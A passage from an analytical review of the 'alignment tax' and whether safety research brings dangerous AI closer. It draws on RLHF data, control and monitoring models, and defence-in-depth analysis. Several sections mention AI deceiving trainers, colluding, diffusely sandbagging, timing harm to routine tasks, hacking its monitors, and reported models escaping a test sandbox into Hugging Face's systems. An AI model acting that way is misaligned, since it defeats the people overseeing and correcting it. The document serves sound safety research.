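Suppose a dangerous superintelligence needs the ability to plan over long periods and robustness, meaning that it keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. A safe one also needs a reliable way to set its aims. Different groups work on the three problems at the same time, so each kind of superintelligence becomes possible when the last part it needs is ready. Now suppose a safety team solves robustness immediately and publishes the solution.

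| Years of work left on planning, robustness and aims | Wait for dangerous and safe AI without the team's solution | Wait with the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 years | 2 and 6 years |
| 2, 5 and 0 | 5 and 5 years | 2 and 2 years |
| 2, 1 and 6 | 2 and 6 years | 2 and 6 years |
| 8, 5 and 6 | 8 and 8 years | 8 and 8 years |

In the first row, robustness was the last thing the dangerous system needed, but the safe one still needs a way to set its aims. Solving robustness widens the gap between them from one year to four. If researchers already know how to set an AI's aims, as in the second row, both systems arrive three years sooner, and there is no gap with or without the solution. In the third row, other researchers would have solved robustness before planning was ready, so the safety team's work makes no difference. In the last row, planning delays both systems.

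Profit can change these results by changing what the other players work on. If robust AI agents sell well, companies may spend the revenue on AI planning, and the dangerous system will come sooner than the table shows. If the sales instead attract companies to designs whose aims are easy to set, the safe system will gain an advantage. AE Studio hopes for something like the second outcome, which the game doesn't rule out.

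Much of the argument depends on the assumption about the hastiest builders. Gleave (2025) supports this assumption in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, arguing that, with leading developers now in several countries, we are only as safe as the least safe model. But hasty researchers also need a lot of computing power, and the companies that have it might wait a few months for a safe version. In that case, a one-year gap might do no harm, though a four-year gap probably would.

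### Three senses of "dual-use"

People on both sides of this debate call safety research "dual-use", but Steiner points out that they mean different things. In the ordinary sense, a dual-use technology is one that people can use directly for good or harm, such as nuclear technology, which can produce electricity or bombs. Alignment methods are dual-use in this sense because the methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb also let a government censor it. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, give the example of China's internet regulator, which reportedly makes AI companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

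In AI safety, "dual-use" often means that work advances both alignment and capabilities, usually as measured on current models. Most of AE Studio's examples are meant to be dual-use in this sense. Steiner instead draws on the technology tree and calls a technology dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies.

A technique can have any of these properties without the others, and only Steiner's sense is directly relevant to the gap. Training a chatbot to be more polite may make it a better product, but no superintelligence will depend on that training. A theoretical result about planning might not improve current models but still be a step towards both safe and dangerous systems.

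### How alignment work can help dangerous systems

Steiner describes two routes. The more obvious is that alignment is a useful capability, since a very capable AI is of little use if it ignores its user's wishes. This is why companies wanted RLHF as soon as it worked, though people disagree about how much it sped up AI development.

A good objection to this view is that a motivation system effective enough to make dangerous AI feasible is presumably good enough to make safe AI feasible too, since otherwise a safety researcher would have had no reason to work on it. Steiner mostly accepts this, but thinks some danger remains because researchers don't solve the whole alignment problem at once. For example, an AI might learn from a reward it gets whenever a person presses a button. While the AI is weak, these rewards steer it towards the tasks people want done, which makes it more valuable.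 A much more capable AI might plan to seize the button. If the method's early success encourages companies to build larger models, they may build such an AI before anyone has a better method.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways safety work could make dangerous AI easier to build. A more useful model earns more money, which its developer can spend on training the next one. Researchers also use existing models to help build new ones. Safety research can produce ideas for better designs. One team increased how much text a model can take in, and wrote that this would not have been possible without interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Some alignment funding may go to capabilities research presented as safety work. Warnings about powerful AI can also attract people who want to build it. Concern about the risks of AI was,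 to varying degrees, a reason for founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which alignment work makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. A developer keeps much of the profit from a release but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. The developer might rightly hold back an obviously unreliable system, then release a more reliable one that fails rarely but disastrously. Guest and colleagues still conclude that institutions can manage these problems and that alignment work is very beneficial overall.

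Steiner also describes how one part of an alignment strategy can make dangerous AI easier to build. A researcher might work on robustness because a later safety method depends on it, but someone else can use the result to make an AI capable in new areas and ignore the rest of the strategy. Alignment itself can be used this way. AutoGPT, an early program that broke a goal into smaller tasks and passed them to a language model, worked only to the extent that the model would do each task faithfully.

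Steiner worries more about alignment research that unlocks entirely new capabilities than about research that makes existing products 5% better. Profitability is therefore a poor guide to both danger and safety. A small commercial improvement may be harmless, while a result with no buyers today may be the last missing part of a dangerous design.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. He calls this work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to make their products acceptable. He also thinks unrestricted systems are much easier to build than aligned ones, because understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal. Aligned systems need complicated restrictions that people will never fully agree on, and people can often remove the restrictions from existing systems. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found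 that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing agents that could cause a pandemic.

The contrast is less sharp than Nielsen makes it. A terrorist has little use for an AI that understands biology but doesn't follow instructions, so an unrestricted system needs some alignment too, and the terrorist would get it from alignment research. Nielsen's main concern also differs from Steiner's. He fears the power that superintelligence would give people even if it did exactly what they asked, so he would count many aligned systems as dangerous. In a later critique of his own essay, he considers the reply that people in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster from a thousandfold increase in destructive power, yet laws and institutions improved enough to cope. He thinks it would be foolish to assume they will improve fast enough this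 time.

### Whether safety researchers are too few to matter

A safety researcher might answer that the rest of the field will make these discoveries anyway. Steiner estimated that roughly 300,000 people were working on AI and 300 on alignment. Guest and colleagues similarly suggest that accidental contributions to capabilities may be small, because so many people are working on capabilities deliberately.

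Steiner responds by counting the people working on the same problem. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning in 2022, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of the subfield. Many of those papers offered simple tricks for current products that no one would build into a superintelligence. Safety researchers choose problems they expect to matter for very powerful AI, so their results are more useful than average to anyone building it. Steiner guessed that each safety researcher had only about ten effective competitors.

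The figure of ten is a guess, and it is probably out of date. Companies that sell AI agents now have strong reasons of their own to work on robustness, but safety research has grown too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. The general point also holds for smaller subfields, where a few people can bring a discovery forward by years. But safety researchers with enough influence to bring dangerous AI closer can also bring safe AI closer by choosing different problems.

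### Judging research by its ratio

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, recommends asking how much a technique improves the chance of success relative to how much it hastens powerful AI. It treats RLHF as both an alignment and a capabilities technique, and says its ratio is poor because it helps a lot with the alignment that companies need to sell a product but not much with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. The post also warns that researchers who join an AI company to work on alignment tend to look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one they can just about defend to their friends.

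Using a ratio is better than sorting research into two categories, and it resembles the condition that a technique must save more on the safe system than on the dangerous one. But using a ratio means assuming that progress of one kind can make up for a lack of another. Some work can't go faster with more people, because each step depends on the last.

Suppose safe AI needs 20 years of theoretical work of this kind, plus a large number of experiments that thousands of researchers could share, and dangerous AI is 22 years away. A technique that completes all the experiments at once but brings dangerous AI forward by four years would accomplish a lot of safety work relative to the time lost, but dangerous AI would arrive two years before the theory was ready. If instead the experiments were the slow part and the theory would take only five years, the same technique would be well worth using.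 The disagreement is partly about which kind of work is holding up safe AI, and nobody knows this with much confidence.

### Yudkowsky's estimate of the extra time

Yudkowsky's 2017 page estimates how much extra time alignment takes by comparing two projects with the same ideas about how to build artificial general intelligence and similar computing power. The responsible project is building an aligned, advanced AI, and hurries where it can while taking enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on what it can do. Yudkowsky proposes that, in the ordinary case, the responsible project will need at least 50% more serial time than the careless one, or two years more, whichever is less.

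Serial time is time on the calendar, as opposed to the total hours that everyone works. If the careless project takes T years, the responsible one needs at least

extra time = the smaller of T/2 and 2 years.

So if the careless project takes two years, the responsible one takes at least three. If the careless project takes ten years, the responsible one takes at least twelve, because the minimum delay is 50% or two years, whichever is less. The claim is also modest because a project qualifies as responsible even if it has nearly a three in four chance of failing. Anyone who wanted to be 95% sure of success would presumably need longer.

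Yudkowsky expects some of the extra time to go into parts that only a responsible project needs, such as tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning or a separate AI that checks the first one. Tests take longer, and more people have to approve each change. The team also has to turn down fast solutions. A large neural network might do a job quickly, but the team may have to find another method if nobody can see how the network works. Nobody knows in advance which part will fail, so the team has to make every part stronger than seems necessary. If engineers had known that the Space Shuttle's O-ring seals would fail, they could have strengthened only those seals.

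The analogies come from fields where failure is expensive. NASA has written almost bug-free software for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. A space probe needs extraordinary checks because no one can correct it after launch. Yudkowsky says most of the cost of a rocket goes into making sure it doesn't explode. He also thinks OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, probably took well over 50% longer to approve each function.

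An insecure operating system is a better analogy for the gap than a rocket, because it can sell well for years before anyone attacks it. A dangerous AI might similarly be profitable until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A rocket that explodes on the launch pad is useless even to a careless builder, so nearly everyone who builds rockets has to pay to prevent such explosions. The rocket is closer to AE Studio's ideal, in which nobody can have the benefit without the safety.

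The NASA figure is hard to apply for a different reason. Engineers write software and can review every line, but developers train a neural network, and its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Yudkowsky himself stresses this in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, which describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted", according to Lawfare, a site on law and security. Even for written software, the cost may fall a long way. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, vastly cheaper. But verification needs a precise specification, and nobody has one for "aligned with human intentions".

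Training reduces some of the extra costs Yudkowsky expected. Developers can often make a model behave better by changing its data or rewards, without building a new part. A careless developer also has to do some of this work to have a product, so it adds to the cost of both the careful and the careless project. Other costs may be larger than he expected, because when nobody can review a system line by line, its developers depend more on tests, which cannot cover every situation a superintelligence might meet.

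The fast solutions are the most uncertain. If a safe system can be a large neural network, as all leading AI systems now are, then the responsible project can use most of the careless project's methods, and 50% more time may be an overestimate. If a safe system can't be a large neural network, the responsible project has to abandon the approach that made AI so capable, and two extra years looks very optimistic. The analogies don't help to choose between these cases.

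*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum post that compares the work needed with that of earlier projects, is fairly optimistic about neural networks. It argues that several older concerns do not apply to language models, and that AI safety is harder than steam engines were but probably easier than the Apollo programme, which it counts as about 3.5 million person-years, including forerunners. Even so, its forecast is that researchers, who by its guess have done 10 to 20% of the work on alignment, will probably not finish in time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

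Neither post tests the proposition directly, because both discuss the total work alignment requires rather than how much longer a project takes if it solves alignment than if it ignores it. Solving even a moderately easy alignment problem could add two years. Yudkowsky's most transferable argument is about how people plan. He recalls an experiment in which students gave nearly the same estimates for how long a project would take in the ordinary case and in the best case, and the projects usually took longer than their worst-case estimates. Someone who thinks alignment will add only 10% to a project may be making the same mistake, however engineers build the system.

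### Techniques that fail together

Cheap techniques might still make a system safe if developers combined enough of them. This strategy, known as defence in depth, is common in other dangerous industries. A nuclear power station, for example, has several layers of protection in case one fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether the strategy would work for alignment.

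They begin with an example of why cost matters. AI systems at the level of 2010 can't cause a catastrophe, so building only those would be safe. But people want what more capable systems can do, and many developers would build them anyway. A safe system therefore has to be a substitute for the one developers want. 2010-level AI is cheap but not transformative, so its low cost does nothing to reduce the cost of safe transformative AI.

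The argument for combining safety techniques is that they are unlikely to all fail at once. Suppose a developer uses ten techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10 billion. If the techniques all fail in exactly the same conditions, the chance is still 0.1, the same as with a single technique.

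The calculation is wrong if there is even a small chance that one condition, such as an AI having learned to deceive its trainers, defeats all ten techniques. If that chance is 5%, the chance of a catastrophe is at least 5%, however well the techniques work otherwise. A single technique with a 1% chance of failing would be at least five times safer than all ten together. An eleventh technique with the same weakness would not reduce that 5% risk, even if it were free.

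Dung and Mai considered seven techniques and six conditions that might defeat them. The conditions are:

- very high or suddenly increasing capabilities
- strong tendencies to deceive that appear early in training
- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly more widely
- tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do
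- dangerous generalisation, in which a model that behaved well in training behaves differently elsewhere

The table gives their judgements of the cost of each technique and the conditions in which it might fail.

| Technique | Cost | Might fail because of |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | low | all except collusion |
| Feedback from another AI instead of people | low | all six |
| Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | low | all six |
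| Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | low | early deception, dangerous generalisation |
| Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge | uncertain | all except early deception |
| Iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs and train a stronger AI on the results | high | dangerous generalisation, and possibly deception and collusion |
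| Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals | high | possibly very high capabilities and collusion |

The three techniques that train a model on feedback share almost all their weaknesses because they adjust the same kind of pretrained model in similar ways. That approach also makes them cheap, since it fits the methods companies already use. Commercial pressure may therefore favour techniques that fail in the same situations.

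Representation engineering is an important exception. Dung and Mai found no evidence that it makes models much less useful, and it has only two of the six weaknesses. If it worked together with debate, dangerous generalisation would be the only condition that could make both fail. So cheap techniques need not share the same weaknesses, and a developer could look for ones that fail under different conditions. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and other ways to limit harm from a misaligned model, which may fail under other conditions. Its ratings come from theoretical judgement about a small selection of techniques, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory.

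Shared weaknesses would do the most damage if they appeared only in very capable systems. A collection of cheap techniques could then prevent the small accidents but not the large one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she asks for it when she is four feet up, it is kinder to refuse, because a better grip will let her climb to a height where the fall could kill her. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail eventually, a safety measure that only delays the failure until AI is more powerful does more harm than good.

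The argument applies to any safety measure that delays failure, but it is strongest for profitable ones because they also help pay for the more powerful system. Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Others would limit the damage when failure comes. Holists also consider what people might learn from the first failure, or the benefits of AI in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues find difficulties with all three replies, partly because every safety measure depends on people and equipment that can fail.

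The problem remains even without the strong assumption that failure is certain. As a hypothetical example, suppose that without a new technique, AI is sure to cause an accident that kills 10,000 people. With the technique, developers build a system whose failure would kill a million. If the technique reduces the chance of failure to one in two, the expected number of deaths rises from 10,000 to 500,000. The technique saves lives on average only if it reduces the chance of failure to below one in a hundred.

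## The view that cheap safety measures are worth having in any case

Some researchers want safety measures to be cheap even if this brings safe transformative AI no closer. Developers use only the measures whose costs they are willing to accept, so the usefulness cost helps to decide how much protection anyone gets. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that developers may be willing to accept very little. Customers can easily switch between companies' language models, so even a 10% performance tax might lose a company many customers in the long run. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions than OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and won more users, though they differed from it in other ways too. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports similar pessimism from industry insiders, who say that it may be impossible to reconcile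 the race for AI supremacy with safety.

### The safety-usefulness tradeoff model

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a June 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris for Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of powerful AI, builds a simple model around this limit. In the model, a developer has to trade the safety of an AI deployment against its usefulness, and the amount of usefulness it will give up is its safety budget. The best available combinations form a Pareto frontier, along which more safety always means less usefulness. As in Christiano's account of the alignment tax, people who want more safety can either improve the techniques or increase the developer's safety budget.

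The following measures and figures are invented. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% without any measures, and the amount of risk each measure removes does not depend on which others the developer uses.

| Measure (invented) | Usefulness given up | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| A second model screens an agent's commands | 1 point | 4 points |
| People review every change to the training code | 2 points | 3 points |
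| A slow, heavily tested agent does the most sensitive work | 4 points | 5 points |

With a budget of 3 points, the developer's best choice is the screening and the code review, which reduce the risk to 13%. If researchers halve the cost of the slow agent, the same budget covers the screening and the slow agent, and the risk falls to 11%. If the costs stay the same but the budget rises to 7 points, the developer can use all three measures, and the risk falls to 8%.

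A developer willing to give up a lot for safety might not train or deploy a model at all if its risks are too hard to reduce. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to hold back in this way "capability restraint" and distinguishes it from progress in making new capabilities safe.

### A developer in a hurry and a developer under pressure

Shlegeris first used the model to think about a "rushed reasonable developer", who shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but can't take its time. For example, the developer might have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous to let them catch up. It then has to weigh the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe against the risk that somebody else's does. The model fits this case well because the developer and a safety advocate would choose the same measures, the ones that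 remove the most risk for each unit of usefulness lost.

Better techniques are clearly valuable to such a developer. Pressure to spend more on safety may not be, because the developer has already balanced the two risks as well as it can, and a shift in either direction could increase the total risk. Easing the constraint, for instance by lengthening the developer's lead, would help more.

Shlegeris concludes from this that capability research can increase a developer's safety budget, which will worry anyone concerned about dual-use research. If a developer gains less and less from each further increase in speed, making that developer more powerful in any way will lead it to spend more on safety. Shlegeris thinks the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to other companies through products, new employees, conversations at parties and hacking. Advances that spread also bring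 dangerous AI closer for everyone.

In the model's other setting, "limited political will", the developer cares much less about these risks, but people who do care have some influence over it. The model still applies if those people can negotiate directly with the developer. Suppose a company's most valuable employees threaten to quit, and it agrees to make changes up to a fixed total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick those they think offer the most safety for the cost. They can also check that the company keeps its promise, because they work there.

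Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, had imagined a much weaker group of ten people who are very worried about misalignment, at an AI company that says it shares their concern but does little about it. They might control 3% of the company's computing power. Their safety measures must also be easy for everyone else to comply with, because colleagues whose work becomes harder will have the measures removed. Shlegeris concluded that researchers should develop techniques that need only a minimal budget, and gave this as an important reason for Redwood's work on control.

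One commenter thought that almost every useful measure affects everyone else's work, except perhaps monitoring the company's own AI use after the fact. The commenter also thought 3% was too high. Ten people among a thousand researchers would make up 1% of the staff, and the company would probably give them less than that, perhaps 0.3%, because it would value their work less than other researchers'. Others suggested that the company might withhold information from the group or stop hiring people like them. These objections concern friction within a company, which benchmarks don't measure, so a small group might find it too much trouble to get a technique adopted even if it leaves a model's performance unchanged.

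### When developers answer to other people

The model assumes that developers choose the safety measures that reduce risk the most for the usefulness they sacrifice. Shlegeris thinks this often won't be true, because much of the pressure on developers may come from regulators, the public, or employees who haven't thought much about the risks. A company under this kind of pressure will try to satisfy those people with as little sacrifice as possible. Suppose a law requires the developer in the table to publish a long risk assessment, which reduces usefulness by 3 points and risk by 1 point. The developer has then given up as much usefulness as it is willing to and still has a 19% chance of causing a catastrophe, although the same sacrifice could have reduced that chance to 13%.

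Shlegeris doesn't expect governments to regulate AI effectively by setting a legal limit on risk. Such a limit might seem to avoid this problem, since each company would look for the cheapest way to stay below it. But he expects companies to impose something like a 10 or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and thinks governments that agreed with this estimate would take far more drastic action than setting a limit. Where the law does set one, he expects the main problem to be inaccurate risk assessments.

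Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a similar criticism of a popular proposal to require companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and there will be great pressure to continue, so Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval.

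This makes the loss of usefulness from a technique a less reliable guide to whether developers will adopt it. Shlegeris suggests also asking how easy a measure is to explain, which groups support it, and whether outsiders can verify it. He has favoured control partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than alignment, even at a company that isn't sincerely trying to make it work.

Shlegeris still thinks that a few employees using cheap techniques could reduce risk considerably, but since *Ten people on the inside* he has come to put relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. Taking the companies' perspective made his proposals more practical, but he worries that it also led him to think too much about what people can do with little influence.

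### How much developers might spend

Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used 6% of its research and development computing power during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Safety work's share of the company's total computing power would be smaller. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the 6% figure doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort.

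Some proposals go much further. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, with 51% serving customers. Ten employees could not arrange sacrifices close to this size on their own.

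Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to roughly estimate how much giving safety research more computing power could reduce the chance of catastrophe. The model's laboratory initially gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, so it helps most if it happens early. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe under the initial allocation. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the period, and the computing power this frees goes to safety research, mostly near the start, the chance falls to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%.

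These figures rest on judgements about risk that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. They do illustrate how a budget can be well worth spending and still leave a great deal of risk. Gan also finds that it matters where the computing power comes from. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI becomes more dangerous, but customers wait longer for better models.

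### Spending heavily on a few dangerous tasks

Another way to make better use of a limited budget is to spend it where the danger is greatest. The researcher Ozzie Gooen proposes this in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026). Gooen argues that the usual objection to very expensive safety measures, that a company paying for them will lose customers, assumes the company pays on every task. If a fraction f of the tasks costs k times as much as usual, the total cost rises by

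f × (k − 1).

If 1% of tasks cost 20 times as much, the total cost rises by 19% (1% × 19), compared with 1,900% if all of them did. Gooen's example is a 100-fold tax on 0.1% of actions, which adds about 10%.

The extra money could pay for more checking while the AI works, or for a different model that is more transparent or more thoroughly tested. Gooen suggests two ways to direct it to the most critical tasks. A company can learn to recognise these tasks. For example, developing a leading AI model is clearly more critical than most other work, and moving a large company's database matters more than moving a small local one. A company can also organise its work so that everything critical passes through a few points, just as companies let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else send them requests.

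Experience with AI agents gives this idea some support. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that Claude Code, its coding agent, asks for permission by default before running commands or modifying files. Users approve 93% of these requests, and over time they stop paying close attention. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports a later trial in which 1,053 testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Asking people to review everything can therefore be less safe than having a program flag what looks dangerous.

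Missing 11% of dangerous commands still limits how much safety a company can gain by sending only the cases it recognises as dangerous to an expensive agent. Even if this agent never causes harm, 11% of the danger remains, assuming that the missed commands are as harmful as the others. False alarms add to the cost. Suppose that 1% of tasks are dangerous, and that the check finds 89% of these but also flags 5% of the safe ones. The company then sends 5.8% of its tasks to the expensive agent. If that agent costs 20 times as much per task, the company's total cost rises by 111%, compared with 19% if the check made no mistakes.

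A misaligned AI might also look for the gaps in such a system. Ordinary mistakes don't depend on which tasks get extra checking, but an AI that wanted to cause harm could wait for a task that the company considered routine.

Developers can also underestimate a task they know is dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. A hacking test obviously needed special precautions, but OpenAI's weren't good enough. OpenAI has since added monitoring for its riskiest work, so it is already concentrating some of its safety spending there.

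Gooen accepts that the idea would fail if risk were spread across too many tasks, but doesn't expect this to happen if companies make a decent effort to contain the risk. Some harms could be hard to confine to a few tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses irreversible threats separately from "diffuse sandbagging", in which an AI deliberately does worse work than it could across many tasks. An AI that slightly weakened each of a thousand safety experiments could give its developer false confidence, even though no single experiment would be worth 20 times the usual cost. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe of either kind in the cases it considers. Concentrated spending is better suited to irreversible threats, such as an AI copying itself to outside computers, because the critical step may be a single action.

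### When AI systems do the alignment research

Leike argues that AI used for alignment research could also bear a very high tax. Because it does not have to compete for customers, it can be much less efficient than an unaligned model and still be worth using. In his example, a 1,000% tax raises the cost of alignment work from 1% to 11% of the cost of developing a new system. That would be affordable, though the same tax would make a chatbot too expensive to compete.

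Leike adds the condition that the performance tax on the next generation of AI must not be much higher than on the current one. Each generation helps to align its successor, so if the tax keeps rising, aligning each new system becomes more expensive. Suppose alignment work costs 1% of development before tax in each generation, but the tax grows tenfold each time, from 1,000% to 10,000% and then 100,000%. The cost of alignment then rises from 11% of development to 101%, and then to 1,001%. If the tax stays at 1,000%, the cost stays at 11%.

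The condition doesn't apply if researchers need to find only one solution that works at every level of capability. They then pay the tax once, and success depends on whether humanity can raise enough money in time. Leike says the tax makes little difference to the outcome unless the cost before tax is very close to the money available. This is too optimistic for the large taxes he has in mind. If $50 billion is available and the solution would cost $5 billion before tax, a 1,000% tax raises the price to $55 billion, which is more than the money available.

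Leike acknowledges that delay matters even without competition for customers, because the world would have to slow or pause AI progress if alignment couldn't keep up. A 1,000% alignment tax may be acceptable if it means running eleven copies of an AI at once. But if it means one AI has to work eleven times as long, a month's research takes eleven months, and a more dangerous system may be built before the research is finished.

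The argument also depends on the quality of the research. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a forum post, considers an AI that largely wants to help but is so eager to score well that its safety work is too sloppy to reduce the risk from later systems. The post calls this somewhat similar to the current situation. Extra computing power helps if people can pick the best of many attempts, but alignment research is often hard to judge, so they may pick the most convincing attempt instead.

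### Reducing risk while the gap remains

Someone who holds this view can agree that cheap measures don't change the cost gap between safe and dangerous transformative AI. A model that screens an agent's commands may not narrow that gap, but it can still prevent some of the harm from systems that companies will build anyway. A larger safety budget doesn't narrow the gap either, though it may make a developer willing to pay for the safe system.

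The benefit of cheap safety measures can be large. Suppose it will take three years to make safe AI as easy to build as dangerous AI, and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe each year until then. The total risk is about 27%. If cheap measures halve the yearly risk to 5%, the total falls to about 14%, even though they don't shorten the three years.

Cheap measures can also make possible work that might narrow the gap. If monitoring lets a company safely use an AI that it doesn't fully trust, the AI can do alignment research, which may lower the cost of a safe system. One of the tasks in *Ten people on the inside* is to develop a model that people can be as comfortable as possible relying on. Gooen's proposal could also help by creating a market for designs that are very safe but currently too expensive for most uses. Such designs may be closer to a safe transformative system than anything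 that sells widely today, and customers with critical tasks would help pay to improve them.

A commenter on the Redwood Research post worried that AI systems are becoming good enough at hacking to attack the programs that monitor them, which could remove much of the protection cheap techniques now offer. These techniques could also give companies a reason to put off harder alignment work. In the example above, if halving the yearly risk meant that closing the gap took six years instead of three, the total risk would be about 26%, almost as high as with no measures.

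## What the record of training on human feedback shows

RLHF is the best available test of these views, because developers have applied it to commercial language models since 2022 and have measured its costs from the start. It is AE Studio's main precedent for a safety technique that pays for itself, and the critics' main example of safety work that brought dangerous AI closer. There is plenty of evidence about its effect on usefulness but less about the gap, and much of the evidence about the gap comes from other kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

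### The first measurements

Anthropic's first measurements used a prompt, a simpler method than RLHF. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with and without a 4,600-word prompt before each test question. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, small models did clearly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On a test of completing stories, models of every size scored slightly lower with the prompt, though question formatting affected scores far more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger alignment methods might still reduce performance.

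OpenAI then used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 hired contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three stages. First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Second, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learned to predict their rankings. Third, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

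The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a prompt with examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should have used only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

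The final training of the largest InstructGPT took only 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's guess of 5 to 20% is higher because it covers all development costs, including staff and contractors. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

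The training also lowered GPT-3's scores on public benchmarks for reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing in more of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning. This made the drops smaller on every benchmark and raised one common-sense score above GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation scores stayed below GPT-3's. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the original model was simpler but worked less well.

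Customers may not have noticed these losses, because only about 18% of their requests involved answering questions or classifying text, the tasks that public benchmarks mostly test. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. So the same training lowered scores on some benchmarks but made the model much more useful to customers.

In Anthropic's first large RLHF study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether alignment training compromises capabilities. Their answer for large models was "an almost-categorical no". They compared average scores on seven benchmarks before and after RLHF. Small models' scores fell, which they described as severe "taxes". Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when they were given no examples first, and did as well as before when they were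 given some. The large models improved on every benchmark except a trivia quiz. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models that had already specialised in it.

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning something new without forgetting what they knew. A less interesting possibility, they say, is that the feedback suited large models best because it came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. They warn that experiments on small models alone can lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. By the same reasoning, a result that reversed between small and large models is weak evidence about models far more capable than those tested.

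### What a model is compared with

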